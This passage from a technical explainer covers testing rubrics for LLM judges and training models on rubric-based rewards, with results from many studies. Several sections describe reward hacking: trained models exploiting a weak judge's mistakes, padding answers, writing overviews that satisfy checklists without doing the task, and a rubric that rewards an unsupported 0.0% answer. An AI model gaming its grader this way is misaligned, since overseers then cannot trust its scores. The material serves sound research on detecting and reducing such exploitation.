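| 3 | FAIL | Gives the cause; recommends an action to investors | 1/2 |
| 4 | PASS | Recommends an action to investors | 1 |

The criterion about recommending an action gets half a point of credit, for summary 3, and a full point of blame, for summary 4. If the author deletes it, summary 4 passes, as it should, and summary 3 still fails because it doesn't give the cause. The criterion about false statements has to stay, since no other criterion catches summary 1. The author should recalculate credit and blame after each deletion. "Gives the cause" also looks dispensable at first, but deleting both that criterion and the one about recommending an action would let summary 3 pass.

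In the security study, the generated checks together accounted for 34 false fails, and the hand-written checks for one. A credit of zero is weaker evidence, because it means that no labelled item needed the criterion, as one would expect if the criterion guards against a rare fault.

### Texts built to have a known label

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers often make test items instead. They take a summary that the experts passed, change a fact, such as who sued whom, and check that the summary now fails the rubric. They can also make changes that shouldn't affect the label, such as replacing "fell by a third" with "down 33%". If the label changes, a criterion is too strict about wording.

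The labels used to test a rubric have to come from a source other than the rubric. Asgari and colleagues had a model write its own test reports, each with an intended verdict, and revise the rubric whenever the judge disagreed. The judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 intended verdicts in every round, but the rubric still rejected 94% of the correct reports. The model had included advice on fixing the weaknesses in the reports it meant to pass, so its tests had the same mistake as its rubric.

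The halal study has a related limitation, which Fauzan and colleagues acknowledge. The same rules produced both the labels and the features that their best systems used, and no halal certification body has audited the rules. High accuracy therefore shows that a system follows the rules, not that a certifier would agree with it. The planted security flaws are better evidence, because the facts about each invented system determine whether a report is correct. For the same reason, someone who hasn't read the rubric should plant the faults.

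### Planted faults in the rubric

Researchers can also plant faults in the rubric itself. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* sets out RIFT, a taxonomy of nine rubric faults, and tests whether they can be detected. Here is how each might look in the summary task:

| Fault | Example | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is well written" | Reliability |
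| Ungrounded verification | "The figures are correct", when the grader doesn't have the source | Reliability |
| Non-atomic criterion | "Gives the size and cause of the fall in profits" | Reliability |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about false statements | Validity |
| Misaligned criterion | "Recommends an action to investors" | Validity |
| Rigid criterion | Accepts "fell by a third" but not "down 33%" | Validity |
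| Redundant criteria | "Profits fell" and "earnings declined" as two points | Validity |
| Hackable criterion | "Contains the word 'fire'" | Validity |
| Miscalibrated weighting | The date of the report counts for more than the fall in profits | Validity |

The researchers took 60 expert-written rubrics and had a language model damage them with the first eight faults, at different levels of severity, to produce 720 faulty versions. They then measured how each fault changed 17 numerical signals. One of these, the *content validity ratio*, comes from a 1975 method for checking tests. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether each criterion is essential, and if $n$ of them say yes,

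$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

With five experts, four votes give 0.6 and two votes give −0.2. In this study GPT-5.5 played all five experts, so the votes may be less independent than those of a real panel.

A statistical classifier identified the planted fault from the changes in the signals 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read each rubric and named the fault, was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and never identified ungrounded verification. The classifier had an advantage because it could compare each faulty rubric with its undamaged original, which an author with a first draft does not have. Still, the result for Opus is a good reason not to rely on a model's opinion that a rubric is sound.

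Merging criteria raised one measure of their average relevance, even though merging creates non-atomic criteria. An author who tried to maximise that measure could therefore make the rubric worse.

The study also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the criteria that the simulated panel rated less essential. Some of these experts may have judged better than the panel, but such a conflict is worth showing to the rubric's author.

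### Whether the labels follow from the rules

An author who has trusted labels for particular cases can also ask whether the written rules lead to them. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, did this for a benchmark that tests how well language models build AI agents for businesses. The benchmark scores each agent on cases with known labels. If those labels don't follow from the company's rules, an agent that applies the rules perfectly will lose marks. Their check has five steps:

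1. A language model lists the separate rules in the company's documents, with a verbatim quotation for each.
2. A judge model reads the rules, the facts of a case and its label. It decides whether the label follows from the rules, contradicts them, or concerns something on which they are silent.
3. If the label follows, the judge lists the rules that it needs.
4. The researchers remove those rules and ask again, for up to three rounds.
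5. As a control, they remove the same number of rules at random.

Removing the cited rules tests whether the judge used them. Because the judge can see the label, its justification may be invented or based on general knowledge. Suppose a company's rules require a reviewer to flag any invoice above the agreed price, and the judge cites that rule to explain a flag. If the judge still finds that the flag follows from the remaining rules once that rule is removed, the flag may not depend on it. If removing random rules also changes the judge's verdict, the judge may just be reacting to a shorter list.

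| Task | Cases | Labels that follow from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging incorrect invoices | 60 | 59 (98%) |
| Recording what happened in customer calls | 50 | 34 (68%) |
| Finding policy violations in contracts | 50 | 28 (56%) |

The contract labels came from an existing legal dataset whose definitions were broader than those in the policy. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that this limits how high scores on the task can be. For the calls, the problems included how many commitments and next steps to record, and an unclear boundary between neutral and positive sentiment.

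The benchmark's human results fit this explanation. Two people built agents for each task with help from an AI assistant. On the invoice task they obtained 92% of the requirements from the simulated client, and their agents scored 0.99. On the contract task they obtained every requirement, but their agents scored 0.66 and 0.43. The contract task may be harder, so these scores don't prove that the labels were at fault.

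When a label doesn't follow from the rubric, the label may also be wrong, or the judge may have misread a rule, so a person has to look at each case. A few labels can be checked this way without any software. For example, suppose the only rule is "at least six of eight key points", and experts gave a FAIL to a summary that states seven points but invents a lawsuit. The FAIL doesn't follow from the rule, so the rubric's author has to change either the rule or the label.

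### Revising a rubric that has passed its tests

Later revision can undo improvements made through testing. Asgari and colleagues asked Opus to review the security rubric learned from labels for ambiguity and gaps. Over four rounds, Opus deleted the open criterion about other weaknesses from nearly every system's rubric, describing it as vague in one of its notes. The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. The labelled reports showed that the criterion was needed, even though the usual advice to remove vague wording would have supported deleting it.

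Rerunning the labelled items after each revision helps, but it only catches faults that those items contain. One revision changed no verdict on the reports used for this check, yet it lowered the pass rate for correct reports on other systems from 96% to 71%. A stricter procedure worked better. It froze every criterion that came from a person or from labels, and allowed other changes only if they caused no new false fail and lost no catch that depended on a single criterion. In nine of ten series of revisions that would otherwise have damaged a rubric, the procedure kept the rubric's results within five percentage points of where they started.

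### When people want different labels

The tests so far assume that each item has one intended label. On contested questions, people may want different labels even when they understand one another perfectly. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI collected rubrics on such questions from about 1,000 people across 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four answers and rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

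After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants gave positive average ratings both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone, though an answer could hardly do both.

Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the rubrics. CoVal-full keeps the conflicting criteria, with an average of 15.4 per request. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. For the manager's request, it includes a warning about the law and a challenge to the stereotype, but neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone. CoVal-core is easier to apply partly because it leaves out what people disagreed about.

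The full version also has to combine people's opinions, so it weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 6 from 16 people gets a weight of $6 \times 2 = 12$, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 gets a weight of 10. With the square root instead, the first would get 24. The choice of root could change which answer wins, even though it isn't based on what people want.

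To test the rubrics, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank three answers to each of up to 20 requests. The three were the answer that the original participants had ranked highest and two new rewrites of it. When the rubric gave two answers different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The full rubrics ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the core rubrics 76%. Averaging hides disagreement between participants, so a rubric can predict the average ranking fairly well and still be wrong about what many individuals prefer.

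When people disagree about the right label, no rewording of the rubric can make it match everyone's view. If 60% of people want a balanced answer about universal basic income and 40% want a clear position, a rubric that always rewards balance gives a label that 40% of them disagree with, and one that always rewards a position gives a label that 60% disagree with. The rubric's author can adopt one group's view and say whose it is, as the prescriptive approach requires, or publish a separate label for each group. Separate labels show users where the groups disagree but leave users to decide which label to use.

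## Training a model on the labels a rubric gives

In the examples so far, a wrong label had no effect on later texts. In reinforcement learning, however, a response's score, called its *reward*, changes what the model writes next. If the reward comes from a rubric, each batch of labels affects the next batch of texts.

### From verdicts to a reward

The usual reward is the weighted sum from earlier sections. The version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also allows for criteria that describe faults, which have negative weights:

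$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ (1 or 0) and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a response has a desired property or avoids a fault.

Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

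Suppose four summaries state two, three, four and five of the eight key points. Their rewards are 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625, which become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a summary needed six points to pass, all four would be labelled FAIL and get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. Developers therefore usually train on the sum, which gives partial credit.

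Suppose all four summaries state the same five points, but the judge wrongly credits one with a sixth. That summary gets a normalized score of 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. When responses hardly differ in quality, one mistake by the judge determines what the model learns.

A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but mistakes that follow a pattern do not. If the judge tends to accept "weaker profits" as stating that profits fell by a third, vague summaries will score higher than they should and the model will write more of them. A judge that was wrong on 5% of verdicts before training may then be wrong far more often, because the model now writes more of the texts it misjudges. Gaps in the rubric can also do more harm as training goes on. Leaving out a criterion about false statements does little harm while few summaries contain any, but training won't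 discourage the model from writing more of them.

### The case for rubric rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Stronger language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, the best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

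The best method was not the weighted sum. It showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating. A further experiment used that method with rubrics from different sources, training on some HealthBench conversations and testing on others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
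| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer, since a judge given the answer but no rubric did about as well as one given a rubric written without the answer. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored well there too. GPQA-Diamond has answer keys, so the smaller gain on it is better evidence of real improvement.

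*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports gains on a wider range of requests. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a larger model used the ways those responses could fail to write a weighted checklist. A judge then scored new responses on each item, with help from a program when code could check that item.

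Checklist feedback was the only method tested that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. It raised the share of FollowBench prompts on which the model met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, and the model's overall score on InFoBench, another test of detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with Skywork, a model built to predict human preferences, helped more on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, but worsened the FollowBench results.

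This study trained the model on pairs of responses rather than using GRPO. The model wrote two responses to each prompt before training began, and training favoured the one with the higher score. This gives a model less opportunity to discover new ways of fooling the judge, but doesn't rule them out. In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist that required the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary or off-topic material. Grading also required a lot of computation, taking about four days on eight H100 processors.

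### Rewards from programs

A model can also learn in training to exploit what a program fails to check. In one checklist example, the task was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The program gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages, while the judge gave them 95 and 0. Averaging the program's score with the judge's separated the two responses. On FollowBench, the combination reached 75.3%, compared with 73.8% for the judge alone and 73.6% for programs alone.

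IFBench (2025) trained models on rewards computed by programs and tested them on kinds of constraint not used in training. Scores on these unseen constraints rose, especially after training on a wide variety of constraints, but remained well below scores on the familiar IFEval types. Answer quality fell because the trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the request it came with. Adding a reward for general quality reduced this loss, but the models then improved less at following constraints.

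### Mistakes that training finds

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how much of a model's apparent progress comes from its judge's mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They regraded the responses using the same rubrics and a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On responses from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

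Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum w_k\, N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 for a new credit and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

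| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These are shares of new credits only, so the 65% doesn't mean that most of the model's total score was undeserved. The rate can also rise because real improvements have become rare, even if the number of mistaken credits stays the same. But the panel's own scores levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising, as we would expect if the model was increasingly satisfying the judge without meeting the criteria. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

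The panel is a stronger reference but still imperfect. Its members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 against the verdicts of medical and science experts. The strong training judge scored about the same, at 80.2 and 80.1, while the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. So when the panel overrules GPT-OSS-120B, the panel may sometimes be wrong. Requiring all three members to reject a credit makes this less likely.

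On HealthBench, which provides a separate check, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak judge still improved the model by this measure, but stopping earlier would have improved it more.

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds. The examples here apply them to the company whose profits fell:

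| Mistake | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | The criterion asks for the size and cause of the fall, and the summary gives only the size | 36.0% |
| Treating something implied as stated | The summary mentions a fire and a fall in profits, and the judge credits it with saying that one caused the other | 34.6% |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | "Weaker profits" counts as "profits fell by a third" | 29.4% |

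The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same. In nearly a third of all the mistakes, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted just one. A rubric author can prevent many of those by splitting the criterion, without paying for a better judge.

### Two panels that disagree about the same answers

The same study also compared the untrained model with the one trained under the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

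The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the average rating changed after training, first on prompts like those used in training and then on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Prompts like those in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
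| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The researchers blame the rubrics, in which criteria for things to include had 90.2% of the weight and criteria against errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. Longer answers tend to score higher on such rubrics, just as longer summaries do when key points are counted.

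However, no doctor compared the answers, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rubric, because the "rubric-free" judges also had a scoring guide. It listed five qualities, including conciseness, and under it the judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The two sets of judges therefore applied different standards, since the rubric mostly counted content and the guide penalised padding.

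The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench, where the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts on which both sets of judges had a clear preference, compared with 82% on the first set of prompts. The researchers connect this with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but those criteria can't explain the ratings, because these judges never saw them and the model had trained on the same rubrics in both cases. The kind of question may matter more, since the trained model's answers to HealthBench prompts were only 1.7 times as long as before training.

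Judges without a rubric can also disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), another study of training on weighted sums, two judges compared untrained and trained models without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

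Whether the medical rubrics are at fault depends on what the label is meant to measure. More false claims make medical advice worse under almost any standard, and a reward with only 3.6% of its weight on checking correctness does little to discourage them. Here the fault is a missing or underweighted criterion, as in the rubric that let an invented lawsuit pass. The loss of conciseness is less clearly a fault, because some readers want thorough answers. Showing that the balance of criteria caused the decline would require training the model again with more weight on correctness, which the researchers leave for future work. They also ran each setup only once.

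### Rubrics that require an unsupported answer

A generated rubric can also require a false claim. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. In one, the user asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about patients in hospital, so an honest answer has to explain that they don't yield a probability.

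A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer that did so scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The rubric treated a lack of evidence about an effect as evidence of no effect. The generated rubric for converting SQL queries, described earlier, had a similar flaw in that it required code for "all the cases".

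To measure how common this is, Qin and colleagues had 11 language models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as the honest one and a checking model found that the high-scoring answer broke the task's rules on what the evidence allowed. The rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

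The measured exploitation rate depends heavily on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues took 45 tasks, chosen because several rubric writers had already failed on them, and changed only the checker, keeping the rubrics, answers and scores from one experiment. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two models also flagged every answer that Opus flagged, but all three used the same written rules, so their agreement doesn't prove that the flags were right.

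The study also did not train a model. The attacker could read the rubric, but a model in training receives only rewards and would have to find the 0.0% answer by chance. Still, a model asked to give one number without hedging will probably produce such an answer fairly often, and this rubric would reward it each time.

Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the 45 tasks from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The reductions for Claude Opus 5 (36% to 22%) and GPT-5.6-sol (42% to 36%) could be due to chance. Rubrics based directly on each task's rules were never exploited, but someone has to notice that the task is impossible before writing them.

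### Better judges and earlier stopping

The strong training judge kept the exploitation rate far lower than the weak one did. It also reduced the decline in overall quality, as rated by judges without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still declined somewhat, as one would expect if the rubric is also at fault. A good judge is expensive because it has to grade every response at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 to 25 times the price of GPT-4o-mini.

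A cheaper use of a good judge is to grade a sample of responses now and then and stop training when its scores start to fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a signal that needs no judge at all, the *self-internalization gap*. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable the model finds those responses with and without the rubric:

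$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

The average is per token. If $\Delta$ rises towards zero, the model's unaided answers are becoming more like those it writes when it can read the criteria. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising until the end of the run, or nearly the end.

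This works because even the untrained model could follow the criteria when given them. Its medical answers scored 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it, and training with the weak judge never raised the no-rubric score above 0.38. The signal can't be used to find a fault in the rubric, though, because the target is answers written to that rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

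Rubric Dropout leaves a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Dropping criteria is meant to keep the model from relying on a superficial trick, such as opening every answer with a list to satisfy "well organised", because the criterion it satisfies is often absent. The method adds no judge calls.

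Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave, first at the best point of ordinary training and then averaged over the last 200 of 600 steps.

| Model and domain | Best point, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
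| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in nearly every case, by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. But in every row, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have scored higher than training for longer with dropout. The best score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, but that can't explain a 10-point difference in science. Dropout is more useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training.

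Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all require clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further. Neither method can add a criterion missing from the rubric.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

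A weighted sum lets a model make up for a missing essential with several easy extras, as in the warfarin example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how much this matters in training. Before training anything, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless rewording.

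Their remedy is *protocol-level rubrics*, in which a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In an urgent medical case, the stages might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

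Grouping criteria changes how much reward the model gains from meeting each one. Suppose three equally weighted criteria share half the total weight, and the model meets each independently of the others. Under a weighted sum, going from never meeting one of them to always meeting it adds $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$ to the expected reward. If the three are grouped, so that they earn reward only when all are met, the same change adds $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.41$ when the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ when it meets each of them 20% of the time.

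The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set is specific to each conversation and resembles the training rubrics. Physicians agreed on the other set, which measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. The researchers call the second score *appropriateness*.

| Model | Conversation-specific criteria | Appropriateness |
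|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training a model on the weighted sum cut its appropriateness score by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, this model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, while the model trained on protocol-level rubrics wrote about 5,300 and met both. Making answers 42% shorter left appropriateness unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the aggregation rule caused part of it. However, a language model applied the physicians' criteria, so these scores have the usual weaknesses of an LLM judge.

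Protocol-level rubrics recovered 38% of the loss. A simpler change, giving the judge the original list and asking for one overall score, recovered about as much, nearly 40%. This method also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, but it doesn't produce separate verdicts that someone could check.

Appropriateness scores remained well below the untrained model's. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the detailed criteria. But ordinary fine-tuning on example responses from the same dataset raised both scores above the untrained model's, so the trade-off is avoidable. That fine-tuning also lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests by 5 to 6 points. The criteria are sorted once per prompt, before training, and the researchers did not measure the cost of running the judge during training.

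### Fresh feedback from experts

All these methods keep the original criteria, even after the model has learned to write answers that nobody anticipated. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead update the grader during training. They train until an expert's scores begin to fall, collect the expert's written comments on recent answers, and use the comments to correct the grader before continuing. The expert was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, and the tasks were writing short stories and planning experiments in AI alignment.

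Results were measured as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers.

| Way of updating the grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No update, original grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten rubric | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
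| Fine-tuned grader | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the rubric helped once for the stories, but later rewrites helped very little. For the research plans, rewriting did no better than the original prompt. This suggests that an author may not be able to keep a rubric ahead of a model by revising it, although the study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

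Even the less demanding option takes a lot of expert time. Rewriting the rubrics for stories took about 3,000 expert grades, and if a person took ten minutes to read and comment on each 1,000-word story, that would be 500 hours of work. Most of those grades were used to compare possible rubrics and check when to stop.

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, as long as it learned from the expert's comments. Within 200 steps, the model started exploiting a grader trained on the scores alone. But a fine-tuned grader's standard is in its weights, where another grader can't read it. The fine-tuned grader still writes reasons before each score, and someone can compare those with the text, but without a list of criteria they can't check whether it applied the right ones.
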